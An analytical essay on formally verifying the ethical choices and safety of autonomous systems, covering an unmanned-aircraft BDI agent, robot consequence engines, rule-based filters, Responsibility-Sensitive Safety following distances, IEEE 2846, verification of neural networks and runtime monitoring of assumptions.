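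A rule against choosing anything bad doesn't help when every option is bad. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, designed an agent for an unmanned aircraft that ranks such options by ethical severity. Normally the aircraft follows plans that the designers assume to be ethical and have checked against the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or a plan has failed, the agent requests new routes from a separate planner, which labels each route with the norms it might violate. The agent first compares the worst violation on each route. If these are equally severe, it compares the number of violations at that level, and then the less severe violations.

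Suppose the brakes fail as the unmanned aircraft lines up for take-off. Turning left would damage the aircraft and the runway lights. Turning right would damage the aircraft and might hit a member of staff, and continuing straight on might hit a manned aircraft crossing the runway. From least to most serious, the policy ranks the violations as damaging the unmanned aircraft, hitting airport equipment, hitting a person and hitting a manned aircraft, so the agent turns left.

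The team verified a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and may keep matching the agent's evasive turns. During model checking, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any point, and each plan could succeed or fail. The team proved that whenever the agent chose a route that violated a norm, every other untried route violated a norm at least as serious. Each proof required exploring 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

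Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The agent relies on the planner's labels, and the 2013 planners were hard-coded for each scenario, so the study did not test whether a real planner would label routes correctly. Scale was also a concern, as *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that verifying four properties of the team's unmanned aircraft took four days.

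The labels record only that a route might violate a norm, not how probable or severe the violation would be. In the brake failure example, if the aircraft could not turn left, the agent would therefore turn right, even if turning right was certain to kill someone and going straight had only a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the manned aircraft. The proof cannot show that this is a mistake, because the agent would be following its policy exactly.

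An error in the 2013 paper shows the same limitation. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the worst outcome, but the program listing reverses the four ranks. An agent that ran the listing as printed would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had obeyed its policy. Dennis and colleagues report that their agent turned left, so the error is probably only in the printed listing. Checking the policy itself requires a different method. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one, an "ethical Turing test" that compares a machine's choices in dilemmas with an ethicist's.

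### A robot that predicts consequences

The aircraft agent gets its information about consequences from a planner. A consequence engine instead simulates each action a robot could take and passes on only those with the least bad predicted outcomes. Winfield and colleagues built one for small wheeled robots and tested it with other robots playing people walking towards a hole. The robot could save someone by getting in their way, and it always succeeded when there was one person. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

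In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine in a form that AJPF could check and placed it in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, while each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The team proved that if someone was in danger and the robot had a safe path to them, that person never fell in. They could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person. A probabilistic model checker calculated that the first person never fell in, but the second fell in with probability 0.71875.

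The engine was nonetheless working as specified. The robot could not detect that anyone was in danger until they moved, so it first moved to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. From there, the hole blocked its way to the second person. The engine predicted the results of only one action at a time, so it could not foresee that a harmless move might leave the robot with no good options later.

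The team also checked the engine separately from the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: a person falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, a person has a collision, or the robot has a collision. This makes 65,536 possible sets of predictions. They proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a person in the hole only if every other action is also predicted to do so. This result does not depend on the layout of the grid, but it applies only to predicted outcomes, so a poor simulator could make the engine select a fatal action without violating the specification.

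The order of priorities was also crude. People's interests always came before the robot's, so the robot would have to let itself be destroyed if the only alternative was to move slightly too close to someone. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this ordering would be too simple for many situations.

### From simulation to physical robots

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, combined a simulator, a planner and a BDI agent in an ethical layer for a physical robot. The layer examines the tasks that the robot's ordinary software proposes. If every task would let a person get too close to danger, the planner suggests places where the robot could step in front of the person. The agent then chooses a task using Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and protect itself, in that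 order. The team chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and did not recommend them as a code of ethics.

In the trials, two small humanoid robots walked around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, with one playing a person. When the robot playing the person headed for a "dangerous" object, the other intercepted it, even when it had been ordered to walk to the same object itself. It carried out the order afterwards. The intercepting robot's predictions of walking times were inaccurate, but it reconsidered its choice about once a second and still arrived in time. The paper describes only one trial for each of five set-ups, so it shows that the design can work but not how often it fails.

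For the formal verification, the team wrote one property for each law. For example, the property for the second law is that the robot chooses a task that takes it further from its ordered destination only if the alternative would put the person in more danger. With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took 43 to 52 seconds. With three tasks, the team stopped the model checker after a week.

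The trouble came partly from impossible situations in the unrestricted environment. The agent could receive information that task 1 was safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is best in such a cycle, so the robot selects nothing. After the team excluded these cycles, the model had 1,708,076 states, the proofs took between 64 and 76 hours, and all three properties held.

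Bremner and colleagues consider it sufficient to check three tasks because the planner adds three. In the trials, however, the planner added its three to two that the ordinary software had proposed, so the robot compared five. The program treats all tasks alike, so the properties probably hold for five, but model checking did not establish this. Theorem proving might suit the problem better, since one proof could cover any number of tasks.

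The model checker also examined a Java model that the team's software generated from the robot's Python code, not the Python code itself. The thresholds needed separate justification. The agent treats two tasks as equally safe if both keep the person at least 1.5 metres from danger. Whether 1.5 metres is enough is partly an ethical question.

### Later developments

Later studies extended the method to machines that work together and to changing circumstances. Dennis describes a project on vehicle platoons, in which cars automatically follow a lead vehicle. The team proved that a car never starts to join a platoon unless it believes the leader has confirmed. AJPF cannot express time limits, so this proof does not guarantee that the other cars have opened a gap in time. The team checked the timing with a different model checker, using simplified versions of the agents.

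The aircraft study assumed that the agent is always in exactly one context that its designers know about. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues address this by having the agent import information about its context in logical form as it reasons. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes related work by Ghosh and Smith, who classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse its behaviour as its surroundings change. *Formal Raising* itself proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development.

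Researchers still recommend the BDI design for robots. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) assigns high-level decisions to a BDI agent so that AJPF can check the code that will run on the robot. It also suggests translating the verified properties into plain language so that people without formal training can judge whether those properties match the requirements.

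### Is a mistaken agent innocent?

Fisher and colleagues say their method can distinguish a robot that causes danger by accident from one that does so deliberately. They call the agent "innocent" if its beliefs were just not accurate enough.

The proof rules out knowingly choosing harm, but people can be at fault in other ways. Suppose a driver pulls out without looking and hits a cyclist. She believed the road was clear, but most people would still blame her for negligence because she should have looked. If another driver overtakes on a blind bend, believing that he might crash but not that he will, most people would call him reckless.

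An agent could satisfy the central formula while behaving like either driver, because the formula restricts the agent only when the agent believes that φ leads to something bad. A car with its cameras switched off has no such beliefs about traffic, so it complies however it drives. An agent that detects less can therefore comply more easily. The overtaking car also complies, because it does not believe that overtaking *will* end badly.

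The 2013 paper partly anticipates the problem of recklessness. It proposes future work to prove instead that an agent never chooses an option that it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options, and to account for how serious each bad outcome would be. The agent would then need probabilities as well as beliefs, and someone would have to decide how to weigh a small chance of a death against a large chance of minor damage.

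Negligence is harder to deal with because an agent's program can treat a lack of information as evidence of safety. The aircraft agent concludes that all is well unless it believes its brakes have failed. Under this common programming convention, known as the closed-world assumption, the agent can reach the same belief whether its brakes are working or its brake sensor is dead.

A defender could reply that the proof was only ever half of the analysis. Fisher and colleagues say that someone must also examine how accurate and reliable the agent's beliefs are. On this reading, investigators can use a finding of "innocent" to narrow their search for the fault. If an aircraft with verified decision rules hits something, they can concentrate on its sensors and planner, and on the people who chose them.

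This seems right but incomplete. Sensor tests show how accurate the readings are, and the proof shows what the agent does with them, but neither shows that the agent takes a reading whenever it should. The human standard that Fisher and colleagues use is incomplete in the same way, because it is unclear whether a driver has "access to" information she could get by turning her head.

### Proving that an agent looks

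Deciding when to look is itself a choice, so a model checker can examine it. AJPF's specification language can refer to an agent's actions as well as its beliefs. For a car at a side road, a designer could require

□( A(pull out) ⇒ B(clear left) ∧ B(clear right) )

where A means that the agent performs the action. The car then needs a positive belief that the road is clear, and the absence of a belief that a car is coming is not enough. Fisher and colleagues verified one rule of this form in 2013, that an aircraft taxis only if it believes it has clearance.

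The belief could still be out of date, or the programmer could have put it there from the start. A stricter rule would require the car to check both directions after it stops and before it pulls out. Temporal logic can express this rule because the rule concerns only the order of actions. The aircraft agent already does something similar, polling the vehicle's sensors before it requests a normal take-off route and following such a route only if it believes it has polled them. A model checker could probably prove this, though Dennis and colleagues did not report trying. The property would need careful wording, because the printed program records that the agent has polled the sensors just before it does so, and the record would exist even if the poll then failed.

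An engineer can specify a duty to gather information and prove that an agent follows it, but must still decide what the duty should require. For example, a rule that a sensor reading may be at most half a second old depends partly on how quickly traffic changes, which is a matter of fact, and partly on how much risk and delay are acceptable. The duty can't require certainty, because the car would then never leave the junction.

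Such proofs also cover only the checks that someone thought to require. They show that the agent activates the camera when it should, but not that the camera can detect a cyclist at dusk. If the manufacturer fitted a camera that can't, the manufacturer was negligent, and proving properties of the agent's program will not reveal it.

### Decision-makers without explicit beliefs

An end-to-end driving network converts camera images directly into steering and braking commands. It has no stored statement such as "there is a pedestrian ahead" and no list of intentions, so B and I in the formula don't refer to anything definite. Researchers can try to infer from the network's internal activity whether it has detected a pedestrian, but a proof that used this inference would be only as reliable as the inference.

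In a BDI agent, a stored belief triggers the plan, and a model checker can follow that connection. A language model steering a robot can also write a reason for its decision, such as "the corridor is clear, so I will continue", but that sentence is an output, and the robot's next movement may depend on something else. Even if a separate program carries out exactly what the language model writes, the language model could write far too many different plans for a model checker to search.

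*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent always obeys a given set of rules. The theorem covers any non-trivial rules that always leave the agent a permitted action. It does not rule out proofs about particular agents, such as the aircraft agent with its 54 states. It also does not strictly apply to a network of fixed size that reacts only to the current image, since a computer could in principle try every possible image, though there are too many for the search to finish in practice.

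Dennis therefore favours a modular design, in which trained components recognise images and plan movements while a BDI agent makes the decisions. The aircraft agent was an early version of this. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the agent's designers expected the planner to use techniques that are hard to verify, so they verified only the choice between the planner's routes. A language model could now replace the planner and suggest what to do in situations that nobody foresaw, but something would still have to label each plan with the norms it might violate. If the language model labelled its own plans, the agent's choice would depend on unverified labels, so a separate simulator like the one in Bremner's robot would probably be safer.

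### Filtering a network's choices

If a network does make the decisions, engineers can put a rule-based filter between it and the motors. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for military drones, an early example, evaluates each plan before the drone carries it out and blocks any that violate its constraints. Luckcuck similarly suggests checking a system while it operates if its decision-making is too opaque to verify in advance.

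A verifier can prove properties of a filter without understanding the network. As with an agent in an unrestricted environment, the verifier assumes that the inputs, here the network's proposals, could be anything. A proof that the filter blocks every action it classifies as forbidden, whatever the network proposes, therefore still holds after engineers retrain or replace the network.

But blocking actions is not always enough. Bremner and colleagues point out that a robot can also do wrong by failing to act, and a filter that only blocks actions cannot make a robot rescue anyone. For a car at speed, doing nothing may itself cause harm. The filter therefore needs substitute actions, which must also be verified.

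De Sanctis and colleagues built a filter that can replace the actions of the rehabilitation robot whose nine SLEEC rules the previous section described. A monitor converts sensor data into conditions, such as "the user is not exercising". An executable formal model of the rules determines what the robot is obliged to do. Another component translates the obligation into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned. The robot's own software can use any technique, including machine learning, and doesn't need to change when the rules do.

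The team tested the system with 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions, and it produced the correct obligation every time. Each response took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of this, and communication and the surrounding software took the rest. The delay hardly matters in a rehabilitation centre, but a car at 30 miles an hour travels about a metre in 76 milliseconds.

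In tests on 110 artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses (basic rules plus their exceptions). It generally stayed below 300 milliseconds for sets of up to about 300 clauses. An artificial set about as large as a published set of 39 rules for a driverless car took 15 milliseconds on average, so speed does not seem to be the main obstacle to using such filters in vehicles.

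The perfect score shows that the software applies its rules correctly. The test program supplied the conditions directly, so the score does not reflect errors in perception. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the score also cannot show that the rules are good. The team demonstrated one rule on a physical humanoid robot, but that prototype could not yet enforce time limits, such as waiting a minute before showing the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may behave unethically in situations that no rule covers, or if it does not carry out an obligation.

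A filter, like an agent, can miss a hazard because it reacts only to the conditions it receives. An end-to-end driving network does not output whether a pedestrian is ahead, so the filter needs its own way to detect one. A recognition network that shares the driving network's cameras and training data would be cheap, but both networks might miss the same pedestrian. A separate sensor, such as radar, would make this less likely, though engineers would still need to measure how often both systems fail together.

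## The factual assumptions behind a proof

A proof about a car's decisions protects pedestrians only if the sensors detect them and the brakes work. It may also depend on assumptions about tyres, weather and other drivers. These environment assumptions are factual, so observation can show that they are false, and some will be false on some days.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

Jackson and Zave's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying. The turnstile's software cannot enforce this directly, because it receives no signal when someone enters. It receives signals when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. To connect these signals to the requirement, the engineer needs facts about the turnstile. A visitor has to push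 the barrier before entering, and nobody can push it while it is locked.

The general relation is

E, S ⊢ R

where E is the set of environment assumptions, S is the specification, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that the statements on the left entail the one on the right. Here S covers only what the machine itself can do, using the signals it receives and the actions it controls.

In this example, the software's deadline depends on E. Once visitors have used up all the coins, the software has to lock the barrier before anyone else pushes it. Hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart, so the specification allows the software up to 760 milliseconds. Suppose the damper wears out and pushes can come 500 milliseconds apart. Software that locks the barrier after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but a visitor can now get in free. The entailment still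 holds, but one of its premises is false, so it no longer guarantees that the turnstile meets the requirement. The turnstile might still meet it if no visitor tries to enter without paying.

Jackson and Zave borrow the grammatical terms "indicative" for statements about how the environment behaves regardless of what the machine does, and "optative" for statements about what people want the machine to bring about. Observing two pushes with no entry between them would refute the indicative statement that pushes and entries alternate, but a visitor getting in without paying would not refute the optative statement that nobody should. Jackson and Zave recommend never mixing the two kinds of statement in one description, and they leave the choice of requirements to the customer.

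A verifier also has to check that the assumptions are consistent with one another, since contradictory assumptions make any requirement provable.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules in which logicians found a gap concerning accidents between other cars, also includes a formula for following distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive it for two cars on a single-lane road. They consider the case where the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it reacts and then brakes only as hard as the rules oblige it to. The smallest safe gap is

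d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_rear) − v_f²/(2·b_front)

or zero if this comes out negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it accelerates during that time, b_rear is the least it brakes afterwards, and b_front is the most the front car brakes.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 miles an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_rear = 4 and b_front = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels 12.9 metres before it reacts and another 87.8 metres while braking. The front car stops in 39.1 metres, so the gap has to be 12.9 + 87.8 − 39.1 = 61.6 metres.

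Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. If the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on and the gap only shrinks, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. This step requires b_rear to be less than b_front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_rear for robotic cars, which can brake better than a typical human driver. Raising it above b_front would make the formula unsafe, because a fast car could hit a slower one before either had stopped.

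To cover a whole journey, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) includes a rule for when the gap becomes too small. The rear car may accelerate by at most *a* for ρ seconds, and must then brake by at least b_rear until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped. The proof is by induction, starting from a safe gap. When the gap first becomes too small, it is still just large enough for the required response to prevent a collision. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary rear car, and the same argument then applies again. The rear car therefore never hits the front car, however long the journey lasts. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in the formal verification of RSS, states the following-distance rule as a theorem about a mathematical model of the cars.

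In Jackson and Zave's terms, R is that the rear car never hits the front car, and S is the required response. E includes at least the assumptions that the front car never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared and never reverses, that the rear car's brakes deliver at least 4 metres per second squared when applied, and that its sensors measure the gap and both speeds correctly.

### The same proof on a wet road

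If rain reduces b_rear from 4 to 3, the safe gap grows to 90.9 metres, and a car that still keeps 61.6 metres can crash. In the formula's worst case, it would hit the stationary car in front at about 13 metres per second, or 30 miles an hour. The software would have met its specification, and a proof assistant would still accept the proof.

Rain affects the front car too, so this comparison is slightly unfair. But even if the front car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe gap is still 77.8 metres. Even with the weaker brakes, 61.6 metres would be enough to avoid a crash if the front car braked at 5 metres per second squared and the rear car did not speed up before reacting.

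Small changes in the other assumptions also matter:

| Assumption | Safe gap at 25 m/s |
|---|---|
| Original values | 61.6 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 90.9 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s², front car at no more than 6 m/s² | 77.8 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 69.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to react | 85.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 100.7 m |

The last row is a little less far-fetched than it looks, because a car that hits a stationary lorry stops much faster than its brakes could stop it.

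### Norms and measurements in one formula

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. This duty explains why the rear car has to keep the distance. That responsibility does not follow from the laws of motion, since a rule against braking sharply with a car close behind would also prevent collisions. People hold the rear driver responsible because that seems fair and practical, but they allow exceptions, and most would blame the driver in front if the front car rolled backwards down a hill into the car behind.

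When two cars meet head-on in one lane, RSS requires both to brake, and the car going the wrong way has to brake harder. If each is travelling at 25 metres per second and the wrong-way car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, with the other values unchanged, they need to be 172 metres apart. The norm that the wrong-way driver ought to brake this hard becomes a factual assumption in the other car's proof, because the cars avoid a collision only if the driver actually does. That assumption may be false, for example if the driver is asleep.

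RSS deals with this by aiming to guarantee only that a car following the rules never *causes* an accident. Another car may still hit it. This is reasonable, but passengers also want to know how often other drivers will break the rules, and they cannot learn that from the proof.

The symbol b_rear expresses both a norm and a factual assumption. It specifies that the car must brake at no less than 4 metres per second squared, and it assumes that the car's brakes and tyres can achieve this on the road it is using. Ice makes the assumption false without changing the obligation. The response time ρ is also both an obligation and an assumption.

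Engineers can measure how hard cars are able to brake and how hard their drivers usually do, but someone still has to choose the value of b_front that the car behind should be ready for. Cars would almost never brake harder than a very high value, but choosing one would make the cars behind extremely cautious. At 25 metres per second, a lane of cars five metres long carries about 1,350 an hour with gaps of 61.6 metres, and about 850 with the 100.7 metres needed if every car ahead might stop instantly. Whether the extra protection is worth carrying fewer cars is a value judgement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to make it, and expect different values for human and robotic drivers and for wet, icy and snowy roads.

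### Who chooses the numbers

In 2022 the IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what a driverless car may assume about other road users. It describes common traffic scenarios and lists, for each one, the aspects of other road users' movement on which the car's designers must assume a limit. IEEE (2022) explained the draft in a set of slides. For a car following another vehicle, the designers must assume a limit on how hard that vehicle can brake (b_front in RSS). For a pedestrian at a crossing, they must assume limits on speed and reaction time, among other things. The scenarios in the slides give no numbers for these limits.

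The limits are supposed to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the slides define as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Taken literally, this includes almost anything that has ever happened on a road. One question in the slides is whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at a moment's notice, and the implied answer seems to be no. But people do occasionally run into the road, and researchers could measure how often. To exclude such behaviour, someone has to choose a rate below which it no longer counts as reasonably foreseeable, and the definition does not give one.

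The working group also reviewed measurements of pedestrian speeds. Average speeds at crossings were between 1.5 and 1.9 metres per second. One study recorded a jaywalker at 4.6, and the highest figure for running was 12.4, roughly the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters. A person standing six metres from a car's path would reach it in 4 seconds at 1.5 metres per second, 1.3 seconds at 4.6, and half a second at 12.4. A car that allowed for someone running at 12.4 would have to drive very slowly past every pavement. The measurements show what each speed limit assumed for pedestrians would cover, but they don't determine which one to adopt.

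By the time of the slides, in January 2022, IEEE had found only two such values set by regulators. German rules allowed a car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, which would make the gap in the example 69.4 metres. United Nations rules for lane-keeping systems treated any braking demand above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. The global regulation that a UN forum approved in June 2026 requires a driverless car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News. This more general target does not settle the following distance either. Many driving instructors teach learners to keep a two-second gap, which is 50 metres at this speed and less than the formula requires.

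The slides describe IEEE 2846 as the only standard that gives a framework for acceptable risk. That seems generous, since the slides also say that the standard sets no criteria for passing or failing a scenario. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers, including how the operational design domain should affect the assumptions. A later guide, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), describes ways to find values for a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds, and check them against the output of the car's safety model. The guide helps a manufacturer that already has a performance target, but someone must still choose the target.

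The working group published an amendment covering more scenarios and road users in May 2026. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and regulators occasionally attend as observers. Companies that build these cars are well placed to say which movements a model needs to limit, but they have less claim to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear. Leaving the numerical limits out of the standard therefore has some merit, if a public body then sets them.

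If each manufacturer chooses its own numbers, two cars that both follow the standard may not be safe together. One company might assume that the car in front never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, while another sells cars that brake at 9. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) confirms that IEEE 2846 doesn't guarantee against this and has no procedure for assessing whether a car conforms. It develops a theory of which vehicles should pass when each is tested separately, so that any vehicles that pass will be safe together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid the problem by supposing that everyone shares the same assumptions. They show that there would be no accidents if all road users kept to those assumptions and responded properly, which is another reason to want one public set of numbers.

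### Perception as an assumption

IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception or prediction, according to the IEEE working group's web page. A proof has to cover them somehow. "Pedestrian" in a requirement refers to a person, but in the car's program it refers to the output of a detector, so a proof about the program applies to people only if the two match.

The zoo's turnstile hardly has this problem, because inserting a coin and sending the coin signal are practically the same event. But Jackson and Zave consider what would happen if the turnstile sent identical signals for coins and pushes. The software could not tell the two apart, although anyone standing there could. A driverless car has a similar problem whenever a person in dark clothing and an empty stretch of road produce nearly the same image.

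To prove something about people, the verifier needs a bridging assumption such as "whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path and within 40 metres, the detector reports one within 0.3 seconds". This assumption, a proof that the program brakes in response to every report, and further assumptions about the brakes could together show that the car stops for pedestrians. But no real detector satisfies the first assumption every time.

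One can still use the proof by working with probabilities. Suppose the specification always holds and E and S entail R. Then R can fail only when E fails, so

P(not R) ≤ P(not E)

If the assumptions fail in at most one encounter in a million, the car breaks the requirement at most that often. When E consists of several assumptions, the probability that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Engineers can therefore use the proof to identify which failure rates they have to measure.

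Measuring them requires a description of what counts as a pedestrian. Jackson and Zave recommend writing down, for every term in a requirement, an informal account of how to recognise what it refers to in the world. For a detector, this account is in effect the labelling instructions for the test images. If the requirement is supposed to protect wheelchair users but the instructions leave them out, the detector could get a perfect score even though the bridging assumption is false.

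Engineers often try to make missed detections rarer by combining sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of one fatality per billion hours. This argument rests on another factual assumption, that the subsystems fail independently. Suppose each of two subsystems fails in one hour out of 32,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if something like low sun also disables both once in ten million hours, joint failures are about a hundred times as common, and 100,000 hours of recordings would have only a 1% chance of including one caused this way. Enough data to measure each subsystem's failure rate may therefore be far too little to show that the failures are independent.

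### What neural network verification proves

Detectors are usually neural networks, so researchers have developed ways to prove properties of the networks themselves. A key property, according to Luckcuck, is that two inputs that look identical to a person should receive the same label. There is no formula for "looks identical", so verifiers instead take one image, let every pixel change by up to a small amount ε, and try to prove that the label stays the same for every image in that range. The range contains far too many images to test individually, so the verification program calculates with ranges of values.

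For example, suppose a toy network looks at two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and reports a pedestrian if h₁ − h₂ is above zero. If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, x₁ is between 0.75 and 0.85 and x₂ is between 0.25 and 0.35. It follows that h₁ is at least 0.40 and h₂ is at most 0.20, so h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.20. The network reports a pedestrian for every image in the range.

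If each pixel can change by up to 0.12, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.08, so the proof fails, even though the true minimum is 0.16 and the label never changes. The bound is too low because the calculation combines the lowest h₁, which requires the first pixel to be dark, with the highest h₂, which requires it to be bright. Better methods keep track of these connections, but they take longer, and the difficulty grows with the size of the network. A successful proof covers every image in the range, but a proof can also fail when no image in the range would change the label.

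Neither result shows that the label is right, because the proof compares the network's output for one image only with its outputs for similar images, not with what is actually on the street. A network that reported "clear road" for every possible image would pass. If a network misses a man in a dark coat at dusk, verifiers may be able to prove that it also misses him in every slightly lighter or darker version of the image.

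The range is also narrow compared with everyday changes. When the man takes a step, many pixels change by much more than 0.05. Verifiers can use other ranges, such as every rotation of the image by up to five degrees, but someone first has to describe the change mathematically. Nobody has a mathematical description of all the images that contain a pedestrian, and anyone who did could use it as the detector.

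These proofs are still useful against some failures, such as a few altered pixels causing the network to label a pedestrian as a lamp post. But checking whether a label is right requires comparing the network's output with what was really there, in a sample of situations like those the car will encounter.

### Closed-loop analysis

A wrong label is dangerous only if it leads the car to do something dangerous. If a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour and its detector processes 20 images a second, missing a pedestrian in three consecutive images delays braking by 0.15 seconds, or two metres of travel. If the detector misses the pedestrian for two seconds, or forty images, the car travels 27 metres, which is more than its stopping distance on a dry road. A test that counts mislabelled images might give forty scattered mistakes the same score as forty consecutive ones.

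Closed-loop analysis examines the network, the controller and the vehicle's motion together. It starts with a set of positions the vehicle could be in and works out every output the network could give there, every command the controller could send in response and every position the vehicle could then reach. It then repeats the process from those new positions. If no dangerous position appears, the vehicle is safe given the assumptions.

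Farrell and colleagues describe a project that used this kind of analysis on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables. The vehicle has no GPS, is pushed by currents, and senses its surroundings with sonar. Researchers verified neural networks that label the parts of a sonar image, as well as aspects of the whole loop. They handled uncertainty about the environment partly by recalculating the vehicle's reachable positions as it ran.

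A simplified version shows what the loop adds. Let x be the vehicle's sideways distance from the pipe in metres. Suppose the network's estimate of x is wrong by at most 0.1, the controller corrects half of the estimated distance every second, and the current moves the vehicle by at most 0.05 a second. After one second, the new distance is at most

|x|/2 + 0.1

because half of the 0.1 error and the 0.05 from the current add up to 0.1. A vehicle that starts within a metre of the pipe is within 0.6 metres after one second, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three, and the bound keeps falling towards 0.2. Errors in perception never disappear, but they don't accumulate either. An analysis of the network alone could not have shown this, because it depends on how strongly the controller reacts.

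The result still depends on the 0.1-metre error bound, which someone has to check by comparing the network's estimates with measured distances. Proving that the network's output is stable under small pixel changes is not enough, because a stable estimate can be wrong by a metre. The bound may also fail in the situations that matter. If a stronger current moved the vehicle by up to 0.2 metres a second, the distance could approach half a metre. If the sonar gave poor images of a pipe that far to one side, the estimates would get worse as the vehicle drifted away.

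### Monitoring the assumptions

Assumptions can become false after a vehicle leaves the factory, so engineers can use runtime monitors to check them, as in the design that compares real traffic with the model behind a proof. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) derives such monitors from the proof itself, which takes little extra effort because the proof already contains a precise statement of each assumption. When an assumption turns out to be false, the monitor sends a warning to the agent in control that the guarantee no longer holds.

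An alarm from such a monitor doesn't mean the system is about to cause harm. Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso compare it to certification, where a regulator approves a system on certain conditions. If the conditions no longer hold, the approval lapses, but the system may still be safe. On the wet road, the car 61.6 metres behind has lost its guarantee, but it will probably complete its journey without an accident.

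Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. A car can compare the braking it requests with the deceleration it gets, but braking gently at 2 metres per second squared doesn't show whether the road allows 4. The car could use rain on the windscreen or slight wheel slip as a warning, though the link between these signs and the available grip is another assumption. A car can detect that the one in front is braking at more than 8 metres per second squared only once this is happening, which may be too late.

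Some monitors therefore use predictions. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a monitor that looked only at a drone's current battery consumption would raise the alarm too late for the drone to get home. A monitor with a model of how the battery drains can raise it while the drone still has time to turn back. The warning is reliable only if the battery model is accurate.

Missed detections are probably the hardest case. A monitor, like a filter on a driving network, needs its own way to detect pedestrians. It could also check whether the images differ from those in the network's training data, but this is not conclusive, because the network may fail on a familiar-looking image and succeed on a strange one.

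Leahy and colleagues also note that an alarm can have two causes. The car may have left the conditions it was designed for, for example by driving onto ice. Or it may still be in those conditions, but the engineers' model of them is wrong, perhaps because the tyres grip less on ordinary dry roads than anyone had measured. The first calls for caution until the car is off the ice, while the second is a reason to doubt the analysis of every car of that type. Leahy and colleagues say that methods for telling the two apart have yet to be developed.

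### Choosing what to do after an alarm

Suppose the monitor correctly reports that the car can now brake at only 3 metres per second squared. The car can drop back to 90.9 metres, which takes about ten seconds if it travels 3 metres per second slower than the traffic, but another driver may move into the gap. If all the traffic slows to about 20 metres per second, 61.6 metres is enough again, but the car cannot make the others slow down. It can pull over if there is somewhere to stop. Stopping in its lane would keep it from hitting the car in front but would expose its passengers and the people behind to a rear-end collision.

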